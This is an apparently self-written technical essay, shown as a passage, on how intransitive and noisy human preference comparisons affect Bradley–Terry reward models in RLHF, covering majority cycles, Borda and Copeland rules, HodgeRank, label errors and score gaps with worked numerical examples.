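| Answers | Groups of three | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 3 | at least 16% |
| 30 | 10 | at least 44% |
| 99 | 33 | at least 85% |
| 300 | 100 | at least 99.7% |

These minimums leave out most of the possible cycles. Thirty answers contain 4,060 triples, and on average 226 of them are cycles. Under impartial culture, adding raters raises the chance that a given triple is a cycle towards 8.8 percent.

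If the majority's verdicts contain even one cycle, no score can match them all, and the same is true of a single rater's verdicts. A matching score always exists if there are no cycles or ties. Liu and colleagues require only that the majority's choice gets the higher score, so their result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Checking every triple is enough to detect any cycle, because three of the answers in a longer cycle always form a cycle themselves. Suppose the majority has A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. If it prefers B to D, then A, B and D form a cycle, and if it prefers D to B, then B, C and D do.

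Raters don't rank answers purely at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to answers of unequal quality. In their model, each answer has a positive weight. A rater picks her favourite with probabilities proportional to the weights, then her second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches one as answers are added. But the guarantee is very weak for realistic numbers. With three raters and weights that differ by at most a factor of two, their formula guarantees a 50 percent chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 answers, though the true chance will be higher.

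A more serious limitation is that this model contains no cycles in the population of raters as a whole. Under it, a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A,B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}$$

where the λs are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with r(A) = ln λ_A, so one score per answer describes the population exactly. Cycles appear only because a small panel of raters is an unreliable sample. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a majority cycle 2.5 percent of the time, but 101 raters do so less than once in a thousand. Liu and colleagues keep the number of raters fixed while the number of answers grows, so new answers keep adding close contests that a small panel can get wrong. The natural remedy for that is more raters. Raters divided equally between accuracy, clarity and brevity are different, because their cycle remains however many of them vote,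 and no choice of weights describes them.

A majority cycle doesn't always involve the best answer. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the votes. Liu and colleagues prove that such a majority favourite also becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. They acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few answers.

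### When disagreement follows a line

Majority cycles may not arise even when raters disagree strongly, provided their disagreement has a simple structure. Suppose A, B and C differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they prevent majority cycles.

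The majority cannot form a cycle here because B lies between the other two answers, so nobody ranks it last. The cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would require more than half of the raters to prefer C to A and more than half to prefer A to B. Two groups that each contain more than half of the raters share at least one member, and that rater would have to rank the answers C, A, B, with B last. The reverse cycle would likewise require someone to rank them A, C, B. With an odd number of raters, the majority's preferences therefore form a ranking, and the answer closest to the median rater's taste comes first.

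A few exceptions don't change much. In a cycle where 10 percent of raters rank B last, the majorities for C over A and A over B add up to at most 110 percent, so at least one of them is 55 percent or less. This limit doesn't hold under impartial culture, where a third of raters would rank B last.

Answers to some prompts can plausibly be arranged on a line by length, and answers to others may be arranged by political leaning. But no line fits the three raters who wanted accuracy, clarity and brevity, because each answer comes last for one of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for answers that differ in several respects.

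A cycle among three answers is also impossible if one is plainly wrong and every rater puts it last. For a cycle to occur, each answer must be good enough to be someone's favourite. Most triples of web pages included pages of different grades, which may be why the crowd's verdicts on them contained few cycles.

### What a pooled score ranks

The Bradley–Terry fit produces a ranking even if the majority has none. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit orders answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for each pair, a model that can give any answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

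The proof follows from how training works. At the best fit, the pushes on A's score from verdicts for and against it balance:

$$\sum_{B}P(A,B)=\sum_{B}\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\kappa\,r(A)$$

Here κ is a small positive number that depends on the penalty. Both sums run over all the answers, with A counted as winning half the time against itself. The left side is A's total win rate. The right side increases with r(A), so the answer with the higher total win rate always has the higher score.

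The answer with the highest average win rate is not always the majority's favourite. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with the answers relabelled, two of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B, so the majority's favourite is C but A has the highest average win rate.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
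| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.31 |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% | −1.24 |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 0 |

Three of the five raters like C best, and C beats both other answers by majority vote. Yet A gets the highest score, because all five raters prefer it to B. A developer using these scores would predict that A beats C 58 percent of the time, but A wins only 40 percent.

Voting theorists judge methods of combining rankings by criteria such as the four that Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply to reward learning. The five raters show that the pooled score can violate three of them at once:

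| Criterion | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If all raters prefer A to B, A ranks above B | met |
| Majority consistency | An answer that more than half of raters rank first comes first | violated |
| Condorcet consistency | An answer that beats every other by majority comes first | violated |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority verdicts form a ranking, the result is that ranking | violated |

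Whether this is a defect depends on what developers want. Two of the five raters rank C last, while nobody ranks A last. A developer who wants answers that few people dislike might prefer A, and one who thinks the majority should decide would want C.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like C best claimed to prefer B to A, A's average win rate would fall to 40 percent and B's would rise to 50, so C would win with 60. They would have to know roughly how the others were voting. Paid crowdworkers rarely know that or care enough, but someone who wanted to influence a public voting site might.

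A pooled score also isn't the average value people place on an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly wealthy customers, most of whom would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of customers lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, and the poorer 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average but loses 80 percent of its comparisons. If the poorer customers gained only 1 unit, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same. No method that uses only the comparisons can rank the answers correctly by average value in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general.

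Pooled scores do rank answers by average value if, roughly, raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when one answer is a joke that some people love and others hate, and the other is a plain reply that everyone finds acceptable. Reducing the influence of strong feelings can also be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

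### What Arrow's theorem adds

Condorcet's paradox shows that majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other rule avoids the problem without giving up something else. With three or more answers, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking, with or without ties, and also satisfy three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
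- How the group ranks A and B depends only on how the raters rank A and B.
- No single rater's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting satisfies all three conditions but sometimes yields a cycle. The Borda count always yields a ranking, but it violates the second condition. For the five raters above, it ranks A above C only because B is in the set. If developers removed B, C would beat A by 60 percent to 40, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

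The relative scores a reward model gives two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers happened to collect. If a dataset contains many slightly worse copies of A, A easily wins comparisons against them, which can raise its score above that of an answer most raters prefer to A.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that such reversals are common or that learned scores are useless. It requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't apply if raters' preferences are always single-peaked. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Ratings of preference strength on a scale shared by all raters would add information, but comparisons don't provide it, and people's ratings are unstable, as the repeated ratings in PRISM showed.

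### One verdict per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that standard reward learning usually respects majorities because of the way developers collect data. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the verdicts may contain cycles. Every win rate is then either 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate depends only on how many others it beats. If one answer beats all the others, it has the highest count and gets the highest score. If the verdicts form a ranking, the scores follow it. Reward learning therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency under this assumption. (The result again needs a penalty on large scores, because an answer may win every comparison.)

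But the "majority" in this result is a single person. Suppose a developer assigns each pair in the five-rater example to one of the five raters at random. A always beats B. The other two verdicts decide the outcome:

| Verdicts | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A and B | 36% | C |
| A beats C | 40% | A |
| C beats A, but B beats C | 24% | three-way tie |

Whenever the recorded verdicts produce a winner, the score ranks it first. But C, which most raters like best, comes first less often than A. If one randomly chosen rater judged all three pairs, C would come first 60 percent of the time.

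Xiao and colleagues argue that the assumption is common because a second rater for every comparison would double the cost. They also cite the InstructGPT procedure, in which labelers ranked several answers per prompt. They don't count how many datasets meet the assumption or test whether meeting it improves a language model. They say that cycles can arise in data that meets the assumption, but pairs taken from one InstructGPT labeler's ranking can't contain a cycle. For those pairs, the result means only that the scores reproduce one person's ranking.

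The assumption also offers less protection than it seems to, because a reward model doesn't learn each prompt separately. Thousands of people may ask, in slightly different words, how to boil an egg, and a different rater may judge the answers each time. Unless the model memorises every verdict, it will learn something close to the average over similar prompts. Win rates then lie strictly between 0 and 1 again, and the Borda result applies better.

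When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote on the pair and training on the result as a single comparison. In the five-rater example, C then has two wins, A one and B none, so the scores follow the majority. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. If all raters have complete rankings, it satisfies all four criteria in the table above. Its main drawback is that it needs many more verdicts. It also discards the size of each majority, so 51 percent counts as much as 100 percent. In Condorcet's paradox, it still gives all three answers the same score.

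### Why single comparisons cannot identify types of rater

Developers might try to avoid these problems by identifying groups of raters and scoring the answers separately for each group. They can't do so if every rater judges only one pair. Suppose half of the raters in one town rank the answers ABC, from best to worst, and half rank them CBA, so nobody there likes B best. In another town, half rank them BAC and half CAB, so nobody likes A best. Raters in both towns split evenly on every pair, so the comparisons look the same however many people take part.

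This also limits what developers can do to represent minorities. Xiao and colleagues propose a goal called group preference matching, in which a language model serves each group of raters in proportion to its size. They show that standard reward learning can miss this goal, and suggest approximating it by giving each answer as often as raters rank it first. The model would then give A and C half the time each in the ABC/CBA town, and B and C half the time each in the BAC/CAB town. But developers who have only single comparisons can't tell the two towns apart, so they can't tell which pair of answers the model should give.

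The ABC/CBA town seems to be a counterexample to Xiao and colleagues' claim that this goal leads to the same mix of answers however developers divide the raters, as long as the Bradley–Terry model fits each group. If developers treat the town as one group, its raters split evenly on every pair, so the model fits with equal scores and each answer appears a third of the time. If they divide the raters into two groups, A and C each appear half the time.

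Two verdicts from the same person are enough to tell the towns apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the ABC/CBA town, but prefers C to B in the BAC/CAB town. Developers can collect this information by asking each rater to judge several pairs of answers to the same prompt and recording who gave each verdict.

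## What a single score learns from inconsistent comparisons

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. No scores can reproduce these results, but a Bradley–Terry fit returns scores anyway. Those scores depend on how often raters judged each pair.

### One cycle, several sets of scores

If raters judge every pair equally often, all three answers get the same score. This is because, in the best fit, each answer's actual number of wins equals the number that the scores predict (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 67 times against B and 33 times against C, or 100 times in total. B and C also win 100 times each. Equal scores predict 50 wins for each answer in each pairing, which also totals 100. The reward model therefore predicts an even split for every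 pair, although raters prefer one of the two answers about two-thirds of the time.

Breaking the tie helps only a little. The ranking A, B, C matches two thirds of the verdicts on A and B, two thirds of those on B and C, and one third of those on A and C, which is 56 percent overall. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B do equally well, and the other three match only 44 percent. Picking the more frequent winner of each pair separately would match 67 percent. Of the 44 points missing from an accuracy of 56 percent, 11 therefore come from forcing a cycle into a ranking, though a developer might blame careless raters for all 44.

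The scores change when raters judge some pairs more often than others. In every row of this table, raters compare A with B as often as they compare B with C, and the true rate at which A beats C is 33 percent.

| Share of comparisons between A and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted rate at which A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0 | −0.37 | 68% |
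| 20% | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | 58% |
| 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 43% |

In the first row, the raters never compare A with C. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the model multiplies them and predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. It fits the verdicts in the data as well as any model could, but its prediction for A and C is wrong. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities for two of the pairs determine the third, so the model cannot represent anything specific to that pair. If the raters had skipped comparing A with B instead, B would have come first, and if they had skipped comparing B with C, C would have come first.

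In the last row, the scores rank the answers C, B, A, even though A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Half of the data are comparisons in which C beats A, and the scores can only fit them by ranking C first and A last.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general result that when no Bradley–Terry scores match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution from which the compared answers come. This happens even without a cycle if the preferences break the product rule, as the earlier win rates of 60, 60 and 90 percent do. When exact scores exist, the mix of pairs doesn't affect the fitted scores, provided there are enough verdicts and chains of comparisons connect all the answers.

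The theorem matters for RLHF because training changes the answers the language model writes. Suppose developers fit a reward model to comparisons of early answers, and the language model then learns to write a different kind of answer. The scores that best fit comparisons among the new answers may differ from the old scores, even if no rater has changed her mind.

Adding a copy of an answer can have the same effect. Suppose the cycle also includes an exact copy of C, raters judge all six pairs equally often, and C and its copy each win half the time against each other. A now usually loses to both C and its copy, while B usually beats both. The scores become 0.17 for B, 0 for C and its copy, and −0.17 for A. The model predicts that B beats A 58 percent of the time, but B still wins only 33 percent of its comparisons with A.

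*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding near-copies of existing answers doesn't significantly change the learned scores. The Bradley–Terry fit in this example is not robust in this sense. The paper adds that a change in the scores isn't always bad when the original dataset was unrepresentative, since the extra answers may make it more complete. But a language model that answers one prompt many times will often produce near-copies, and the number of each kind is little evidence of what raters prefer.

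### Separating scores from cycles

Researchers can measure how much of a set of preferences scores can express. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for this that is known as HodgeRank. Applied to log-odds, it starts from Y(A,B), the log-odds that A beats B, and looks for the scores whose gaps come closest to these values:

$$\min_r \sum_{\text{pairs}} w(A,B)\,\big[r(A)-r(B)-Y(A,B)\big]^2$$

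Here w(A,B) is the number of times raters compared A and B. The cyclic part is what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the score gaps. When raters judge every pair equally often, an answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero.

Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for A over C. A's score is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1/3. B's is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0, and C's is −1/3.

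| Pair | Log-odds | Gap between the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

The minus sign in the last row means that the cyclic part favours C over A. It therefore favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 2/3 in log-odds. We can find this value directly by adding the log-odds from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The score gaps cancel around the loop, which leaves only the cyclic part. The sum is 2, so each of the three pairs contributes 2/3.

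A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent of the time, and A and C split their comparisons evenly. The least-squares scores predict 58, 58 and 66 percent, which understates the two clear preferences and adds a preference for A over C that the comparisons don't show. Maximising the likelihood, as reward-model training does, gives almost the same scores, with 0.32 for A, 0 for B and −0.32 for C.

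Jiang and colleagues compare this with currency markets. Exchange rates are consistent with a single price for each currency only if nobody can profit by trading around a loop back to the first currency. If we read the odds between answers as exchange rates, a trader who went around this loop would multiply her money by e², or about 7.4.

Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle, as the earlier split based on Singh and Davidov showed. If the log-odds of A over C were 0.1 instead of 0, these preferences would form the ranking A, B, C, but their cyclic part would still be larger than the gaps between neighbouring scores.

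It's hard to say how large a cyclic part must be to matter, because the benchmark changes with the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so raters' preferences involve 45 log-odds. Ten scores have only nine degrees of freedom, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the log-odds. The other 36 degrees of freedom belong to the cyclic part. If the 45 log-odds were random numbers, the scores would still explain a fifth of their squared size on average. With three answers, they would explain two thirds. In the example above, they explain only one third, less than we'd expect from random numbers.

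Chance also produces cyclic parts. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compares each pair of three similar answers 20 times. The log-odds estimated from her verdicts will sum to zero around the loop on average, but in a typical sample the sum will be off by about 0.8.

When some pairs were never compared, checking every triple is not enough to find all the inconsistency. Suppose raters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and the first answer usually wins each time. The four answers form a cycle, but no three of them were all compared with one another, so no triple shows the inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the cyclic part into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency that appears only in longer loops. When most of it is within triangles, they suggest trusting the ranking at a coarse scale but not a fine one. We might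 believe that the 4th item is better than the 60th without believing the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th. Similarly, the crowd workers could order web pages by grade but perhaps not within a grade.

Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a measure of how reliable a ranking is. This measure is informative only if the comparisons form loops. A dataset with two answers per prompt and one comparison between them has no loops, so separate scores for each answer can match any verdicts, and the cyclic part is zero whatever the raters prefer.

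### Random and systematic errors

Cycles among preferences aren't the only thing that makes verdicts inconsistent. Raters also misread answers and click on the wrong button. Suppose that a share ε of all verdicts are reversed at random, whichever answers the rater was comparing. If A would win with probability P without these errors, it now wins with probability

$$P'=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

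With P = 0.9 and an error rate of 20 percent, A wins 74 percent of the time. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, slightly less than half their original value. A remains the favourite, as does any answer that would win more than half the time without errors, as long as fewer than half of the verdicts are reversed. The order of the average win rates also stays the same, because the errors shrink every win rate towards one half by the same proportion. Under equal sampling, the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates, so their order doesn't change either.

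Random errors make the data less informative. If they reduce a 55 percent preference to 53 percent, raters have to judge the pair about 2.8 times as often to establish with the same confidence which answer people prefer. Developers can make up for the loss by paying for more judgments.

However, random errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At an error rate of 20 percent, no answer can win more than 80 percent of its comparisons, so no log-odds can exceed 1.39, however much better the answer is. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent, and A beats C 98.8 percent, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. After the errors, the rates are 74, 74 and 79 percent. Under the model, the two 74 percent rates imply that A beats C 89 percent of the time, not 79, and the log-odds add up to 0.75 around the loop. HodgeRank would assign a cyclic part of 0.25 to each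 pair, although the rater's underlying preferences follow a single set of scores.

When sampling is uneven, this compression can even change the order of the scores. Suppose four answers have true scores of 4.6 for A, 4.4 for B, 2.2 for C and 0 for D, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Without errors, the fit recovers all four scores. With 20 percent of verdicts reversed, the gap between A and D shrinks to 1.35, while the gaps between B and C and between C and D shrink to 1.05 each. This puts B 2.09 above D, so B now scores higher than A. The only pair in the wrong order is A and B, which no rater compared.

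Errors that depend on the answers do more harm. Suppose raters sometimes pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, so the shorter answer loses 40 percent of the comparisons it should win. If shorter answers should win half the time, 20 percent of all verdicts are wrong, the same share as before. The table shows how often a shorter answer wins under each kind of error.

| Rate without errors | 20% of verdicts reversed at random | 40% of the shorter answer's wins reversed |
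|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 48% |
| 90% | 74% | 54% |

A shorter answer now wins a majority of the verdicts only if it deserves more than 83 percent of them. More verdicts of the same kind would increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

A preference for longer answers, like the earlier habit of always choosing the shorter one, may not make the comparisons inconsistent. If every extra hundred words adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning, the verdicts still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but a shorter answer that should be ahead by 0.4 will lose more often than it wins against one with a hundred more words.

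Counterbalancing corrects for position, but developers can't counterbalance length or wording, because a long answer is long in every comparison. They have to compare answers that differ in length but not in quality, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Either way, they must decide how much of raters' preference for longer answers is a mistake, because some readers do want more detail.

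Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, warns that subtle, systematic biases pass from the data into the model, and that training too hard on a reward model amplifies them. For example, a reward model may learn a small bonus for length from raters who chose between answers of 100 and 200 words. If the score keeps rising with length, the language model can produce answers of 2,000 words, which those raters never judged.

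### When only the order has to be right

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict how often raters choose each answer. It only has to put the answers in the right order. If r is the true score and r̂ the learned one, they require that for any two answers,

$$\big(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)\big)\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)>0.$$

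The product is positive when both gaps have the same sign. Sun and colleagues call this goal "order consistency". It is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Halving all the gaps between scores, as random errors roughly do, wouldn't change which answer scores highest.

Sun and colleagues assume that raters make mistakes but pick the truly better answer at least half the time, and more reliably when the true gap is larger. If raters are right more than half the time on every pair, then in the long run most verdicts on each pair favour the better answer, so the true ranking agrees with more verdicts than any other. This argument doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula. But the assumption excludes the difficult cases. In a cycle there is no true order to recover, and a bias towards length can make the better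 answer lose most of its comparisons.

They also prove a bound for a model that agrees with a high share of the verdicts, though not all of them. Write that share as 1 − δε, where ε is below 0.15 and δ below 1. If raters are accurate enough on all but a share κ of the pairs, the model orders at least

$$1-4\varepsilon-\delta-\kappa$$

of the pairs correctly. The bound is weak for realistic data. Suppose a model agrees with 99 percent of verdicts. The best choice of ε and δ is then 0.05 and 0.2, which guarantees the right order for 60 percent of pairs, minus κ, and raters count as accurate enough only if they are right about 97 percent of the time. The theorem says nothing about models that agree with 85 percent of verdicts or fewer. If a fifth of verdicts are wrong at random, no model can agree with more than 80 percent of new ones. The theorem therefore supports order consistency as a goal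 more than it shows that ordinary comparison data can achieve it.

The experiments cover noisier data. Sun and colleagues used six language models, three base models and their fine-tuned versions, to answer prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They replaced human raters with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The simulated rater picked the better of two answers with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the true scores and β is the rater's skill. They varied β from 0.5 to 10 to produce datasets of 40,000 comparisons with 5 to 38 percent of the labels wrong. They trained reward models on each dataset, used them to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured the true score of the answers picked.

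More labeling errors led to worse answers, but how much worse depended on the training method. Besides the Bradley–Terry loss, Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method that ignores the pairing. They labeled each answer as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart, and used its log-odds as the score. Answer quality fell less with the classifiers as the error rate rose, and the Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), describes the same set of more than 12,000 runs.

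These simulated errors are mild. A rater who picks the better answer with probability σ(βΔ) follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with all the true scores multiplied by β. Reducing her skill, β, makes her verdicts less informative, but it doesn't create cycles or favour longer answers beyond what the true scores already do. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order of the reward model's scores. The experiments therefore show how well the two methods work when verdicts are less informative, but they don't test what happens when verdicts are systematically wrong.

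Label errors also depend on which answers developers choose to compare. Sun and colleagues calculate that a rater with β = 1 labels about 67 percent of random pairs correctly if the true scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With β slightly above 3, she labels 84 percent correctly. Tripling the spread of the scores would have the same effect as tripling her skill, β.

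To test this, they scored ten answers per prompt and trained reward models on comparisons between the two in the middle. These models often failed to improve the answers. Models trained on the best and worst of the ten did much better. Randomly chosen pairs had, on average, score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs. Comparing answers to different prompts gave larger gaps and better reward models, especially when the answers to a single prompt were similar. This may not work with human raters, because the simulated rater scored every answer on one scale, whereas a person would have to decide whether advice on boiling an egg is better than a summary of a tax law.

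### Why perfect consistency makes scores infinite

If A wins 19 of 20 comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln 19, or 2.94. If A wins 18, the gap is 2.20. If A wins all 20, a larger gap always fits better, so changing one verdict moves the estimate from 2.94 to infinity.

The same thing happens with more answers. Butler and Whelan cite a condition that Lester Ford published in 1957. Finite Bradley–Terry scores exist for all the answers if and only if they cannot be divided into two groups where the first group won every comparison with the second. Verdicts that form the ranking A, B, C fail this condition, since A won all of its comparisons with the other two. Without a penalty or an early stop, training would push the scores apart forever.

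The scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other answer. This requires verdicts that contradict each other, either directly, as when A beats B once and B beats A once, or through a longer cycle. With three answers and a single verdict on each pair, the verdicts form either a ranking, which sends the scores to infinity, or a cycle, which makes them all equal.

Butler and Whelan describe what the fitted model predicts for each pair of answers. If chains of wins run in both directions between two answers, the predicted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run in only one direction, it is exactly 0 or 1. If there is no chain either way, any probability fits equally well. For example, if A beat B, C beat D, and there are no other comparisons, the data give no basis for comparing A with C. A typical reward dataset consists mostly of such isolated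 pairs, because each prompt has two answers and one verdict.

Reward models still produce finite gaps between scores, for two reasons. A reward model learns from similar prompts together, so opposite verdicts on similar pairs push its scores in opposite directions. Developers also limit the scores by stopping training after one pass over the data or by penalising large scores.

When the verdicts are consistent, the strength of the penalty determines the gaps between scores. With one verdict on each pair in the ranking A, B, C and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, the scores are 1.76, 0 and −1.76 at λ = 0.1, and 3.39, 0 and −3.39 at λ = 0.01. The developer's change to λ raises the predicted rate at which A beats B from 85 to 97 percent, even though the raters gave the same three verdicts. Sun and colleagues mention a related criticism that DPO, which has no separate reward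 model, can overfit when preferences are deterministic because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

The information about gaps therefore comes from raters' inconsistency, and close pairs provide most of it. With a hundred verdicts on two equally good answers, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2. If the true gap is 4, the standard error rises to about 0.75, because only about two of the hundred verdicts favor the worse answer and that number varies. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own theory and recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in score. This conflicts with their finding that distant pairs produce better reward models for best-of-N sampling. Raters make fewer mistakes about the order of distant pairs, but their verdicts on those pairs give less information about the size of the gap.

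The gap between two scores measures how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. If one egg answer is a copy of another with "minutes" misspelled, raters might choose the correct one 99 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 4.6. Suppose two other answers recommend different doses of a medicine, only one of which is safe, and raters without medical training pick the safe one 60 percent of the time. That gives a gap of 0.4. The spelling mistake lowers the score more than ten times as much as the dangerous dose does, although hardly any of these raters would agree with that weighting if someone explained the difference between the doses.

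### From an order to an average

The gaps matter because RLHF raises the average score of a language model's answers. Suppose the model can either always give answer B or give A half the time and C half the time. All three sets of scores below rank the answers in the order A, B, C.

| Scores of A, B and C | Average when always giving B | Average of A and C | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | A and C at random |
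| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | always B |

Choices like this come up whenever a style of answering usually works well but sometimes fails. For example, a joke may improve most answers and ruin a few. Whether the language model should risk one depends on how much the good jokes help and how much the bad ones hurt, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

The utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern obtains it by asking about gambles directly. Offer a rater the choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. At p = 1 she prefers the gamble, and at p = 0 she prefers B. The continuity condition implies that at some p in between she is indifferent, and her utilities then satisfy

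$$u(B)=p\,u(A)+(1-p)\,u(C).$$

The independence condition makes this work for more complicated gambles. It requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. When these conditions hold alongside completeness and transitivity, choosing the gamble with the highest average utility always matches her preferences.

A Bradley–Terry gap reflects how often a rater picks one answer over another, which need not match the difference in utility between them. Suppose C is badly wrong and the rater would give up B only for at least a 90 percent chance of A, with C otherwise. With utilities of 1 for A and 0 for C, B is worth 0.9. Her comparisons might still produce Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, which put B exactly halfway. Training on those scores would favour a model that gives A 60 percent of the time and C 40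 percent, for an average score of 1.2, over one that always gives B and scores 1. The rater would prefer the model that always gives B, because the mix of A and C has a utility of only 0.6.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a closely related problem. Developers fit the reward function to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, which may lead to worse behaviour than the data would allow. Lambert calls this objective mismatch, because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately, not to produce a good language model. Two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different gaps between their scores.

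In practice, developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting version. With the usual form of this penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, not a rater's skill. Suppose a prompt has two answers that are equally likely at the start, raters prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, and β is 0.5. With accurate labels, the gap between the scores is 2.20 and the trained model gives B about 1 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the verdicts are reversed at random, the gap falls to 1.05 and the model gives B 11 percent of the time. A still ranks above B, but users see B about nine times as often. A weaker penalty could correct this for one pair but not for all pairs at once, because random errors shrink large gaps by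 a larger proportion than small ones.

The same calculation shows that the choice of pairs can change which answer the model favors. In the cycle with win rates of two thirds, sampling all three pairs equally gives the answers equal scores, so training doesn't change the model's starting probabilities. If raters never compare A with C, the scores for A, B and C are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. A model that started by giving each answer a third of the time would then give A 76 percent of the time, B 19 percent and C 5 percent. If the missing comparison were A with B instead, the model would give B 76 percent of the time.

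One way to get better gaps is to collect more than the direction of each preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signals that tend to accompany strong preferences, such as fast responses. Because some people are faster than others, it compares response times only within a group, such as one rater's verdicts. The training loss favors scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one, with a larger gap for comparisons that the rater decided faster. With only one comparison in a group, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

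The ResponseRank paper tested its method on artificial data with known true scores and simulated choices and response times. In the two noisy versions, about 8 percent of the choices were wrong, and in a third version none were. To judge the gaps separately from the order, the paper measured the correlation between the true and learned distances between items, ignoring which item came out ahead. ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 percent as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times. The paper also reports gains on language data, using agreement between annotators as the signal of preference strength.

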